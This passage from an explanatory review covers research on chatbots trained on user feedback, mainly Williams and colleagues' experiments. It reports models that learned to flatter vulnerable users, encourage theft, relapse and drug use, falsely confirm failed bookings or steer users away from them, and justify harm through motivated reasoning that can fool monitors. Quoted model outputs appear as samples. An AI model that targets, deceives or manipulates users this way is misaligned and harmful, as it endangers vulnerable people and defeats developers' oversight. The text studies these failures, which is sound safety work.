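Slingshot AI's mental-health chatbot, Ash, has gone through a similar process without any change to the model's weights. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) had AI agents study recent conversations and propose new system prompts, the chatbot's standing instructions. Over eight rounds, the researchers excluded candidates that did worse on safety or sycophancy tests and kept the one that brought the most users back the next day, provided it beat the current prompt. Multiplying the measured gains gives a 29.4% rise in next-day return, but the researchers estimated the rise at 13.2% after correcting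 for the tendency to select prompts that scored well partly by chance.

They chose return visits over clinical measures because symptom questionnaires burden users and dropout biases the results. They also cite evidence that heavier use of Ash is associated with greater improvement in depressive symptoms. That association makes the choice more defensible, but people who feel better may be more willing to keep using the app.

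Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, then used explicit multi-turn credit on the same product. Their model takes a conversation up to a candidate reply and makes 39 predictions about what the user will do. Some cover the next few messages, and others, such as whether the user returns to the app, cover several days. The reply's score is a weighted sum of these predictions. They trained the chatbot to prefer higher-scoring replies, and more users came back in a live A/B test.

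Before deploying it, the researchers tested different reward weights on simulated users. Rewarding only the user's agreement raised predicted return by 95% as much as rewarding a balanced set of 26 signals. Policies rewarded for agreement and similar signals also drew shorter messages from users. Signs of distress fell, but the researchers attribute this to users disclosing less rather than feeling better. In a deployed product, more return visits and less visible distress would have looked like success.

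The balanced reward worked well for choosing among replies. But when the researchers optimized it directly with reinforcement learning, the chatbot's replies grew from 116 to 253 words with little added content, and simulated users disengaged more often.

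## The 2024 experiments on manipulation of vulnerable users

A company that averages feedback over millions of users can miss harm to a small group of them. Williams and colleagues tested this risk by training chat models on ratings from simulated users. In one experiment, only 2% of the users rewarded harmful replies. The model learned to give harmful replies to those users and sensible advice to the rest.

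### Four settings and a simulated rater

The researchers picked four uses of a chatbot in which they expected training on user feedback to produce harmful behavior. In the therapy setting, a user says she is tempted to drink, gamble, steal or do something else she may regret, and the model also sees notes about her history and character traits. In the booking setting, the user wants a flight, a hotel, a restaurant table or a ticket, but the booking tool always returns an error that only the model can see. In the advice setting, the user is unsure whether to do something risky, such as gambling online or skipping medication. In the politics setting, the user asks a question that looks neutral but reveals her views.

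Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, enough that the model never received the same one twice. The advice setting has an extra step after the model's first reply, in which GPT-4o-mini estimates how likely the user is to go ahead and the software uses this estimate to draw the outcome at random. Users who go ahead report that they enjoyed it, which tends to raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation.

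A language model also supplied the ratings. In most settings, the researchers instructed Llama-3-8B-Instruct to take the user's perspective and rate the latest reply from 1 to 10. They found it too unrealistic in the advice setting and used GPT-4o-mini there. The software averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it, so a 50% probability each for 7 and 8 produced a rating of 7.5.

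Real users only occasionally give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the language models were very bad at imitating this. The researchers therefore ranked the conversations by rating, treated the top sixteenth as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and left out the rest. After each update, the new version of the model held a new batch of conversations, and the cycle repeated until ratings stopped rising.

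Training was multi-turn in the booking and advice settings, where the model wrote two replies and the ranking used their average rating. Both replies got the same label, so the first received credit for the user's reaction to the second. In therapy talk and politics, the conversation ended after one reply, so the training was single-turn. The 2% result comes from therapy talk.

### Learning from thumbs

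The update used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each reply. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) bases the method on the finding by psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

KTO starts from the same log-ratio as direct preference optimization, which measures how much more likely a reply has become:

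r(s, a) = log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) )

Here π_ref is a fixed reference copy of the model. The value of a labelled reply is then

λ₊ · σ( β · (r(s, a) − z₀) ) for a thumbs-up

λ₋ · σ( β · (z₀ − r(s, a)) ) for a thumbs-down

and training raises the average value. The reference point z₀ measures how far the model's replies in general have drifted from the reference copy. The two λs set how much good and bad examples count, and β sets how soon the effect levels off.

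Williams and colleagues used a β of 0.1. If training makes each token of a 200-token reply that got a thumbs-up 10% more likely, the log-ratio is about 19, and with z₀ at zero the σ term rises from 0.5 to 0.87. A second increase of the same size raises the σ term only to 0.98, so KTO's training signal for a reply weakens once training has made that reply much more likely.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat direct preference optimization on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, even though it learns from weaker information. It could also do so with up to 90% fewer good examples.

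Williams and colleagues treat KTO as a stand-in for whatever method a company might use, because they see the flawed feedback as the root cause. In early experiments, they trained the model to imitate its best-rated conversations. The results were similar, but the model learned more slowly and less reliably.

### What the models learned

The first experiments assumed that every user was gameable, meaning that harmful means could lead the user to give positive feedback. The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training and at first behaved almost entirely well, apart from some cases in the advice setting. The table shows its average rating before and after training in each setting:

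| Setting | Model replies per conversation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Booking | 2 | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| Advice on risky acts | 2 | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Politics | 1 | 6.8 | 9.6 |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. This surprised the researchers, because the model could find better-rated replies only by chance, and the best-rated ones often went against its safety training.

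In therapy talk, the model came to encourage whatever the user was tempted to do. One user, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets, was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The model called her plan clever, told her to restock carefully so nobody would notice, and added, "You're not stealing, you're just borrowing against your future winnings."

In the booking setting, the model often claimed that a failed booking had gone through. At other times it cast doubt on the user's plans, or asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong. In the advice setting, it learned to leave out the drawbacks of risky acts, and many more users went ahead with them. It told one transplant patient that missing a dose of their anti-rejection drug probably wouldn't make much difference. The average rating in this setting rose by only about one point because it was already high.

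The model already tended to agree with users about politics, and training strengthened this tendency. When one user suggested that political change sometimes requires violence, the trained model agreed and praised Stalin.

Some of these habits carried over to settings the model had not trained on. After training on advice alone, its average rating in the booking setting rose from 2.9 to 7.7 because it began lying about bookings. Training on therapy talk alone raised its rating in politics to 9.6, the same as training on politics. But training on bookings didn't raise its rating with gameable therapy users.

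The researchers repeated the experiments with Google's Gemma-2 models, which have 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour increased substantially in these as well. They regard the Gemma results as a lower bound because they had tuned the training less carefully for those models.

### When only a few users reward harm

Some people who use a therapy app probably don't want encouragement to relapse, and many would rate a difficult truth above validation. Williams and colleagues therefore split the therapy users into two groups. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and these users gave high ratings to validation. The other users, described as independent, gave high ratings to replies that discouraged the harmful behaviour.

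After training a model with 2% gameable users, the researchers gave it two nearly identical cases. In both, a restaurant owner called Mateo had shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife, and wanted to control his anger. When the notes about him described him as receptive to feedback, the model praised his honesty and suggested looking for the causes of his stress. When they described him as believing the chatbot was infallible, it told him to yell at his staff and family more often.

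The average ratings show the difference between targeting and indiscriminate validation:

| Model | Gameable users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Trained on gameable users only | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.5 | 7.1 |

Training only on gameable users made the model very unpopular with other users. Training on the mixed population raised its ratings from both groups, although its rating from gameable users rose only about half as much.

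### Why 2% is enough

Suppose that gameable users rate validation 0.9 and caution 0.4, while other users rate validation 0.2 and caution 0.8. With 2% gameable users, the average ratings are:

| What the model does | Calculation | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Caution for everyone | 0.02 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 0.8 | 0.792 |
| Validation for everyone | 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.2 | 0.214 |
| Validation for gameable users only | 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.8 | 0.802 |

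Targeting only gameable users earns 0.01 more reward than being cautious with everyone. If the share of gameable users is q, the gain is 0.5q, which is positive for any q above zero.

A gain of 0.01 may seem too small to affect training, but the other 98% of users don't necessarily push against it. Suppose that the model has one parameter for its probability p of validating a user whose notes say "gullible", and another for users whose notes say "independent". By the single-turn formula, the gradient for the first parameter is

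0.5 · q · p(1 − p)

The ratings of the independent users don't appear in it. A small q slows learning but doesn't change its direction. A company with a million rated conversations would still have 20,000 from the 2% of users who are gameable.

Now suppose that the model can't tell the two groups apart, so one parameter controls its replies to everyone. The gradient becomes

p(1 − p) · [ 0.5q − 0.6(1 − q) ]

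which is positive only if q is above 0.6/1.1, or about 55%. The measured ratings give almost the same threshold. Compared with the original model, the one trained on gameable users alone gained 4.3 points with gameable users and lost 5.4 with the others, so it would come out ahead only if more than about 55% of users were gameable.

A real network uses the same parameters for all users, so training on one group also affects replies to the other. The result suggests that this interference was weak when the notes made the groups easy to distinguish.

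A developer who looked only at the average rating would not have noticed the manipulation. In a population where 2% of users are gameable, the measured ratings imply that the average rose from 6.74 to 7.13 after training on the mix. Almost 90% of that rise comes from the other users, whom the model now serves slightly better.

### How clear the cue must be

In the intermediate case, the model has an informative but imperfect cue. With the invented ratings, validating the users who show the cue raises the average rating only if more than about 55% of them are gameable. By Bayes' rule, the cue must then be about 59 times as common among gameable users as among the others if 2% of all users are gameable, but only 1.2 times as common if half are.

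Williams and colleagues tested other cues, but only in populations where half the users were gameable. In one test, the notes on gameable users differed from the notes on other users only in colour preferences. A gameable user might have a lucky red armband and another user a blue stress ball. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and learned it faster than when the notes called them gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first. Colour identified gameable users perfectly in this test, so by the same arithmetic the model could also learn to use it when only 2% of users are gameable.

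The researchers also removed the notes altogether. The model still learned quickly when the users' first messages differed clearly, but a model limited to one reply struggled when the differences were subtle. In another test, the opening messages were identical, so the model could learn about the user only from her answer to its first reply. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

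That is a ratio of less than 4, far below the 59 needed when 2% of users are gameable. Only about 7% of the users the model treated as gameable would be gameable, so it would earn higher ratings by staying cautious unless it acted only on the clearest cases. Williams and colleagues also expect these rates to depend on the share of gameable users. The evidence for targeting a tiny minority is therefore strongest when the model has a clear cue, such as a stored profile.

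### Safety data and filters

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round, using two public human preference datasets, one from Anthropic and the other PKU-SafeRLHF. Even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harm. One likely reason is that these examples seldom resemble a therapy session with a gameable user, so they mostly affect the model's replies to other prompts.

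The second defence was a filter. GPT-4o-mini read the conversations selected for training and vetoed harmful ones. Williams and colleagues compared four versions:

- a general instruction to identify harmful replies
- a long list of principles for the filter to apply
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with a veto for anything above 2
- the general instruction again, but with vetoed conversations added to the thumbs-down examples

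Filtering often reduced harm, but none of the four versions was clearly best. Combining the scoring version with the extra thumbs-down examples brought no further benefit.

The filters failed in two ways. In therapy and political conversations, they removed most of the harmful examples and left only much milder ones, but the model still learned to produce harmful replies from these borderline cases. If a slightly more encouraging reply is always preferred to a slightly more cautious one, training can make the model more encouraging than any approved example. Removing a bad example also doesn't make the behaviour it shows less likely, as Cursor found when it discarded its coding agent's broken tool calls.

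In the booking and advice settings, the filter often missed the harm. The researchers had told it that users couldn't see tool errors and that hiding one counted as deception. With this filter, the model didn't learn to claim that bookings had succeeded, but learned to discourage users from booking instead. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival but worried about reading subtitles. When the booking tool failed, the model trained with the filter didn't mention the error. It agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer first.

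A user will eventually discover a false booking, but may never suspect that the model talked her out of a real one. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the experiments, Carroll (2024) compares removing forms of manipulation one at a time to a game of whack-a-mole. As long as the feedback rewards manipulation, removing one form leaves the model an incentive to find another, which may be harder to detect. The experiments used GPT-4o-mini both as the filter and to measure most of the harm, so both steps could have missed a kind of manipulation that it tends to overlook.

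An audience member asked whether a developer could identify gameable users and exclude their feedback. Carroll thought this might be possible, since the trained model can sometimes explain which traits make a user gameable, but the researchers had not tried it. If the developer missed some of these users, training would still reward the model for manipulating them.

### What the benchmarks missed

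Williams and colleagues then ran three public tests on the trained models, in which higher scores are worse. The first measures how far a model's accuracy on quiz questions shifts when the user hints at an answer. The second measures how much the model's comments on a piece of work change when the user says she likes it, dislikes it or wrote it. The third measures the share of unfinished sentences for which at least one of 25 completions is toxic.

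| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in comments | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice on risky acts | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

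Two of the models trained on gameable users, one for therapy talk and one for politics, became noticeably more sycophantic. But the booking model, which routinely lied, scored the same as before, and the model that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better. The model trained with safety data looked safest, even though that data had done little to protect gameable users.

These tests don't include the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. When the researchers asked one targeted model whether to try methamphetamine, it advised strongly against it. When they added two character traits, dependence on the chatbot and a belief that its words were absolute truth, it recommended the drug. A test with realistic user profiles could catch this behaviour if it included the right traits. The researchers also recommend closely inspecting the model's replies to users in the training data. A developer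 could sample these replies without knowing which traits matter, but an outside evaluator usually can't.

Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Attackers normally plant backdoors on purpose, but here ordinary personalization produced something similar. The researchers suggest that a user could even accidentally train a model to behave harmfully when given her stored profile.

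### Reasons the model wrote for itself

To see how a therapy model trained with 10% gameable users would justify its advice, the researchers had it write in a private scratchpad before each reply. The model had not written such reasoning during training. Its first explanations were vague, so the researchers told it to ask itself repeatedly why it wanted each goal.

The model almost always justified harmful advice as being good for the user. In one example, a user called Pedro had been off methamphetamine for three days and was afraid he would lose his job because he was exhausted. When the notes about him listed the traits of a gameable user, the model wrote in its scratchpad that the drug would help him keep his job. Given the same message but notes listing different traits, it planned to warn him about relapsing.

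The researchers then made the advice as hard as possible to justify by adding that thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill the user. In most replies, the model still recommended the drug, on the grounds that the doctors were wrong. It reached the opposite conclusion in only one of 20 replies, the only time the researchers saw written reasoning stop it from giving harmful advice. They call this pattern of justifying harmful advice "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after the human tendency to find arguments for what one already wants to do.

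In rare cases, the model explicitly wrote in its scratchpad that it aimed to exploit the user. This is poor evidence of a hidden plan, as the researchers acknowledge, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. In Pedro's case, the scratchpad included the reason "I need to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy", but the training conversations ended after one reply and return visits earned no reward. The model may have invented a plausible motive because the prompt required one.

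*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) supports the broader finding. It reports motivated reasoning on five tasks after standard reinforcement learning that didn't reward or penalize the reasoning itself. The motivated reasoning appeared when instructions given after training conflicted with what training had rewarded. The paper also finds that such reasoning can fool models that monitor it for misbehaviour.

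### How realistic were the experiments?

The researchers wrote the users' preferences into the rater's instructions. In the overspending scenario, for example, they told the rater that a gameable user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". In the booking scenario, they told it that the user didn't like errors. The experiments therefore show what training can do if some people reward such replies, but not how many real people would.

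Against the objection that most people are more sensible than the simulated users, Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of susceptible users is enough for a model to learn manipulation. They suggest that people may like validation, rate a reply before its harm appears, or fail to see what the model did, and that a few might reward harmful behaviour deliberately. This is a good answer to the objection, but it is less convincing when susceptible users are rare and the model can't easily recognize them.

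The instructions also affect what counts as manipulation. Gameable therapy users wanted validation before the model replied, and although their notes described them as "gullible", they gave high ratings only to replies that supported what they were leaning towards. The model learned which users to flatter, and flattered them in dangerous ways, but it could earn reward without changing anyone's mind. The advice setting is closer to manipulation in the usual sense, because the first reply affects what an undecided user does, which affects her later ratings.

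Another objection is that the researchers designed the scenarios to favour bad behaviour, since the booking tool always failed and risky acts always turned out well. They agree that this is somewhat unrealistic, but say they aimed to show that harm can emerge, not to measure how often it would.

The constant booking errors probably matter less than the fact that the conversation ends before anyone arrives at the restaurant to find there is no table. Each error message is in the model's input, so rarer errors would slow down learning without removing the incentive to lie. The always-pleasant outcomes in the advice setting are also harder to defend than the booking errors, because encouragement would receive less reward if some users came back hurt or in debt. The researchers suggest that a model could learn to encourage only users likely to enjoy the experience, if it had enough information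 to predict who would.

All the experiments used simulated users, who may differ from real people. Williams and colleagues say that repeatedly deploying a model to collect feedback from real users would have been very expensive, and potentially unethical in these settings. They instead cite a concurrent study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people judging their answers.

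They also note that, as of 2024, the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm had occurred on some of the few platforms known to optimize for user feedback, including the companion app Chai. This suggests that the training may have contributed, but companion apps may also attract more isolated or distressed users, and nobody has shown that the training caused those replies.

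### Later evidence

No other team appears to have published a direct replication with new simulated users or with real ones. The nearest real-world parallel may be Meta's assistant, which learned from users' heart reactions to say needless goodbyes. Han and colleagues found examples that repeated the farewell many times in the version that gave heart reactions the most weight. This is feedback gaming, but it didn't single out vulnerable people, most of whom would have found it merely odd.

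In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined whether models target vulnerable people when a business gives them a reason to. They first recorded which of two options each of 15 models recommended to customers, then added a hidden instruction to promote the other option. For example, a model that had always recommended a $420 refund over a $150 voucher now had to promote the voucher.

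Fourteen of the 15 models followed such instructions. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the hidden option in at most 2.1% of replies. Twelve models used a customer's distress or lack of money as an argument. To measure targeting, the researchers compared customers who mentioned a difficulty with customers who said the opposite. Among nine open models, the instruction increased exploitation by 6.7 percentage points more for anxious customers than for calm ones, and by 10.4 points more for those short of money than for those with plenty. It didn't increase exploitation of people who had nobody to talk to, and people who said they understood little were exploited slightly less than those who claimed to know more.

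These models received instructions rather than rewards, so the experiment doesn't test whether user feedback would teach them to target anyone. It does show that many models can already use a disclosed weakness to persuade someone, which leaves them less to discover by chance during training.

The same experiment is also relevant to filters, because it measured how accurately models judge whether a sales push exploited the customer's situation. Language models without special training averaged at most 62% accuracy, while classifiers trained for the task reached 79%. The trained classifiers did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training examples.

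## Whether more turns made the behaviour worse

In Williams and colleagues' experiments, the model that targeted 2% of users wrote only one reply per conversation, so it had no later message to influence. A model can therefore learn to target users with harmful behaviour without being rewarded for how its replies affect later turns. Comparing the one-reply settings (therapy talk and politics) with the two-reply settings (booking and advice) can't show whether such rewards make the harm worse, because the settings also differ in their users, tasks and raters.

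We can learn little about longer horizons from the booking setting, even though the model wrote two replies. The user can't see that the booking failed, so a false confirmation gets a good rating immediately. Training would therefore reward the lie even if it credited each reply only with its own rating.

### An act between two replies

In the advice setting, the first reply can raise a later rating, because users who go ahead with a risky act enjoy it and tend to rate the next reply higher.

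Suppose that 30% of users go ahead after a reply that lists the risks, and 80% after a reply that leaves them out. Users who go ahead rate the assistant's next reply 9.5 out of 10, and the others rate it 8. That next rating then averages 8.45 if the first reply listed the risks and 9.2 if it left them out. Leaving out the risks therefore earns a higher total rating over the conversation, as long as users rate that first reply less than 0.75 points lower.

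Single-turn training would leave out that 0.75, but it might still favour the one-sided answer if users liked reading that answer more. Williams and colleagues found that training greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. They report no run in which the first reply got credit only for its own rating, so it is unknown how much of the increase came from the second rating.

(Conversations could also end early, because a language model estimated how likely the user was to leave. One appendix describes a conversation's score as the average of its ratings, another as their sum. A sum would reward the model for keeping the user talking, and an average would not.)

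### Runs of up to ten turns

In exploratory experiments, Williams and colleagues assigned credit over as many as ten turns. Training was unstable, and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly compared with one or two turns. They conclude that their method didn't optimize well enough, and they expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve. *Position* (2026) argues instead that short-horizon ratings cause the harm, because they reward immediate satisfaction.

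It's also possible that the extra turns gave the model little opportunity to earn more reward. The researchers give no figures for these runs, so choosing between the two explanations depends on how the training worked.

The method seems to be a weak optimizer. It gives every reply the label of its whole conversation. If ratings vary by chance, independently from one reply to the next, averaging over ten turns reduces the effect of a single better reply to a tenth, but reduces the chance variation only to about a third. Detecting the improvement then takes roughly ten times as many conversations. Most of the study's runs also generated only one conversation per opening, so mediocre replies could reach the top sixteenth because the user was easily pleased.

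The model also finds better strategies only by chance. If a manipulative plan needs three particular replies, and the model writes each 5% of the time, the plan appears once in 8,000 conversations. A typical training round had 160 conversations per environment.

A reply that won the user over for good would raise all nine later ratings. Under the same assumptions about chance, it would stand out nearly three times as clearly in a ten-turn average as an equal improvement would in a one-reply conversation. But there is also a case for a small effect. Carroll and colleagues point out that a model may earn less reward than it otherwise would during the turns it spends influencing someone. Influence increases total reward only if the later gain exceeds that loss.

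Gameable users in these experiments already rewarded a single bad reply, so planning over several turns may have added little reward. Harm also reached 100% in the worst therapy scenarios, so the measure could not have shown any increase there.

The ten-turn result is weak evidence for or against the idea that more turns make the behaviour worse, because an unstable optimizer could miss a large effect. One useful check would be whether the optimizer can learn a harmless strategy that takes ten turns. Williams and colleagues may well be right that better methods would find more manipulation, but scenarios in which users approve of harm immediately are poorly suited to testing this.

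### Learning who the user is

A second turn helped when the model didn't know what kind of user it was talking to. In the therapy tests without stored notes, half the users were gameable, and the researchers varied how clearly the opening message showed which kind the user was. In the clear version, a gameable shoplifter argued that a big company wouldn't miss one phone, while an independent one admitted to half wanting somebody to step in.

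In the subtle version, both gameable and non-gameable users made excuses. One gambler wanted a few hours at the casino after a stressful week, and another believed in a system for beating the lottery, but only the lottery player was gameable. The model struggled to tell such users apart with one reply but had no trouble with two.

Even when the openings were identical, the model learned to target gameable users from their answers, though it often guessed wrong.

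The subtle version is the study's closest to a matched comparison of conversation length. But a second turn changes two things at once. The model can read the user's answer before it replies again, and the first reply can be rewarded for what follows.

The improvement could come from the model reading the user's answer, without any credit across turns. Even if training scored each reply separately, the model could open with an ordinary reply, see how the user responds, and then validate the user if they seem to want it. Credit across turns would also reward opening replies for the information they draw out.

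Learning a user's type is also different from changing the user. The rater's instructions fixed in advance which replies each therapy user would like, so no first reply could turn an independent user into a gameable one. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour they found feedback gaming. They think "feedback tampering", a term from Tom Everitt and colleagues, fits better when a model changes people more deeply and lastingly, for example by altering their preferences or values. The advice setting comes closer to tampering, because the model affects what the user does and how she feels afterwards, but it doesn't test for a lasting change in her values.

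Identifying users and slowly persuading them depend differently on the horizon. Carroll and colleagues note that some kinds of influence, such as manipulating someone's preferences, need a minimum number of steps. A model can't carry them out during training if its horizon is shorter than that. But one question may be enough to learn a user's type. The two-turn tests are therefore good evidence about identifying users, but not about slow persuasion, the kind of manipulation that a longer horizon should encourage most.

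### When a revealing question pays

Credit across turns can reward a model for asking a question just to find out whether a user is gameable. In the invented ratings from the 2% example, gameable users rate validation 0.5 above caution, and other users rate it 0.6 below. If all users open the same way and the model can't tell which are gameable, it gets the highest average rating by being cautious with everyone, as long as fewer than about 55% of users are gameable.

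Now suppose the model can first ask a revealing question, such as whether the user likes to be told what to do. The question's own rating is lower than a cautious reply's by c. If the answer identifies the gameable users, the model can validate them at the next turn and gain 0.5 in a share p of conversations. Over two turns, the question pays if

c < 0.5p

The model can use the answer at every later turn, so over n turns without discounting, the condition is c < 0.5p(n − 1). The table shows the cost below which the question pays:

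| | 2% gameable | 5% gameable | 10% gameable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Credit over 2 turns | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Credit over 5 turns | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Credit over 10 turns | 0.09 | 0.225 | 0.45 |

With 2% gameable users and two turns, the limit is less than a tenth of a point on a scale from 1 to 10. A question that most people find slightly unhelpful would lower the score by more than that. Over ten turns the limit is nine times higher, so a longer horizon could lead to more targeting if the optimizer can learn from delayed gains.

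Single-turn training doesn't reward a question for what the model learns from the answer. If q is the probability of asking and c is the immediate reward lost by asking instead of replying, the gradient is −c · q(1 − q), so training makes the question rarer whenever c is positive. But a question from a therapist may not lower the reward, because many people like being asked about themselves. If they rate the question above a cautious reply, single-turn training reinforces asking, and the model can still use the answer.

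Answers are also less reliable than this calculation assumes. Suppose the model validates 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others after hearing their answers, the rates from the test with identical openings. Its gain at the second turn is then

0.5 · 0.75p − 0.6 · 0.2(1 − p)

which is positive only if p is above about 24%. Below that, the model has no reason to pay for answers of this quality.

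The football experiment by Zhang and colleagues is a harmless counterpart. In one part of it, every candidate reply was a clarifying question, so the models were learning which question to ask. The researchers trained on the same pairs of questions with different rankings. One ranking came from a reward model that had learned from single-turn preferences. The other depended on whether the simulated user's answer led the model to the right final answer. The table shows the accuracy score on all test questions:

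| Base model | Before this training | Single-turn reward model | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Ranking questions by the final answer one turn later taught all three models to ask more useful questions, while single-turn scores clearly helped only one. The difference may not come only from looking further ahead, because the ranking by final answer also used the correct answers. If the later reward were the user's approval instead, the same procedure would favour questions that reveal how to please the user.

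### One reply or four in counselling

Baldo and colleagues made the most direct comparison of single-turn and multi-turn training. Their reward model predicts which counselling reply a clinical psychologist would prefer. To check quality separately, they had each version of the trained model hold ten-turn conversations with simulated patients, and a judge model scored each conversation from 1 to 6.

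In single-turn training, the mark peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end, while the reward-model score kept rising. The part of the mark that covers natural, unformulaic communication fell most steeply.

Adding turns neither prevented this reward hacking nor clearly made it worse. The marks again rose and then fell as the reward climbed, and the researchers describe the curves as similar to the single-turn ones. They had reason to hope that multi-turn training would reduce the hacking, because the reward model would receive the policy's earlier replies as input and might give a lower reward when one reply after another began with "Okay".

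Their remedy, Dynalize, adds penalties during training:

1. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent samples with their scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one new penalty to the list.
2. A smaller model checks every reply against the current list, and each match takes 0.5 off the reward.
3. The software drops a penalty once the sampled replies no longer trigger it.

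With these penalties, the single-turn model ended at 3.80, and two other judge models also preferred it to the model without the penalties. Marks also stayed high in the multi-turn run, where each penalty counted at most once per conversation.

The penalties also show which habits each kind of training encouraged. The single-turn run produced 20 penalties and the multi-turn run 13. Both sets include penalties for asking several questions at once, offering menus of options, hedging on simple questions and commenting on where the conversation is going. Only the multi-turn set includes a penalty for a stock closing question and explicit penalties for unearned praise.

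A later single-turn run, with a retrained reward model, also led to a penalty for praising the patient's insights, so credit across turns may not be the cause of the flattery. Differences between individual runs could easily be due to chance, especially when the penalties come from such small samples.

For that later run, Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 training pairs in which the preferred reply avoided the habits they had found. The policy still hacked the new reward model. They describe the new habits as mostly different, although their list again includes stacked questions and long restatements of what the patient said.

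These experiments are more about reward hacking in general than about manipulation. The model got no reward for the patient's approval, and a reply's effect on the patient could increase the reward only if her next message made a high-scoring answer easier to write.

### Few other comparisons

A clean test of whether longer horizons increase manipulation would vary only γ and keep the simulated users, conversations and algorithm the same. No published experiment appears to have done this. *UserRL* (2025) compares ways of dividing credit among turns, including equal credit for every turn and credit for later rewards, but it does so to train better assistants, not to measure manipulation.

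Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, studied deception directly. A model played a seller who wants a buyer to come to a house showing. They measured deception by how much further the buyer's beliefs about the house were from the truth after the conversation than before, as estimated by another language model. Of the five measures they tested, this one agreed best with human ratings.

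The model scored 0.42 for deception before training. Multi-turn training that penalized misleading the buyer cut this to 0.11, so assigning credit over a whole conversation can make a model more honest if the reward favours honesty. Multi-turn training on the seller's success alone left deception almost unchanged at 0.44. This is weak evidence that pursuing a goal over several turns does little harm, because the seller's success fell from 0.52 to 0.40 in the same run, and a seller that had become more successful might have behaved differently. Abdulhai and colleagues also had no single-turn version for comparison.

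Zhu and colleagues used simulated users to compare immediate and delayed rewards for the mental-health chatbot Ash. For each message, they generated several replies and kept the one with the highest predicted reward. When the reward was the user's return over the following days, the predictions differed little between replies. Choosing replies this way raised the predicted return rate by only 0.8 percentage points and users' agreement with the chatbot by 0.1. When the reward was agreement, agreement rose by 7.3 points, an effect the researchers call sycophancy. The study selected among replies and did not train the model, but the sycophancy came from rewarding what users wrote back rather than their return days later.

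## Harm learned from single replies

Flattery can raise a model's reward within a single turn, because the rater reads the reply before scoring it. Suppose a user asks whether her novel is ready to send to publishers, and the model says yes. She enjoys the answer, can't easily check it, and gives it a thumbs-up. Publishers reject the novel months later, after her rating has entered the training data.

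### When the reward favours agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when single-turn training makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. It starts from the ideal outcome of RLHF with a penalty for drifting from the original model. In that outcome, training multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(kr), where r is the reply's reward and k sets how strongly training favors high-reward replies, and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

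Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees with probability p. Let m₁ be the average of e^(kr) over its agreeing replies and m₀ the average over its correcting replies. Training then changes the probability of agreement by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀)

If agreeing replies score 1, corrections score 0 and k is 1, a model that agreed 20% of the time before training agrees 40% of the time afterward. A model that agreed 1% of the time rises only to 2.7%, so training adds little agreement when the model is already very likely to give the correct facts.

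Because of the exponential, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose that every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing replies score 0 and the tenth, unusually charming, scores 5. Corrections have the higher average (1 against 0.5), and gentle training (k = 0.1) makes them more common. At k = 1, m₁ is 15.7 for agreement and m₀ is 2.7 for corrections, so the same reward makes agreement more common.

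Shapira and colleagues also measured how often actual reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a wrong hint from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". A model wrote 64 replies that endorsed the wrong answer and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them. On 30–40% of the prompts, the replies that endorsed the wrong answer scored higher on average.

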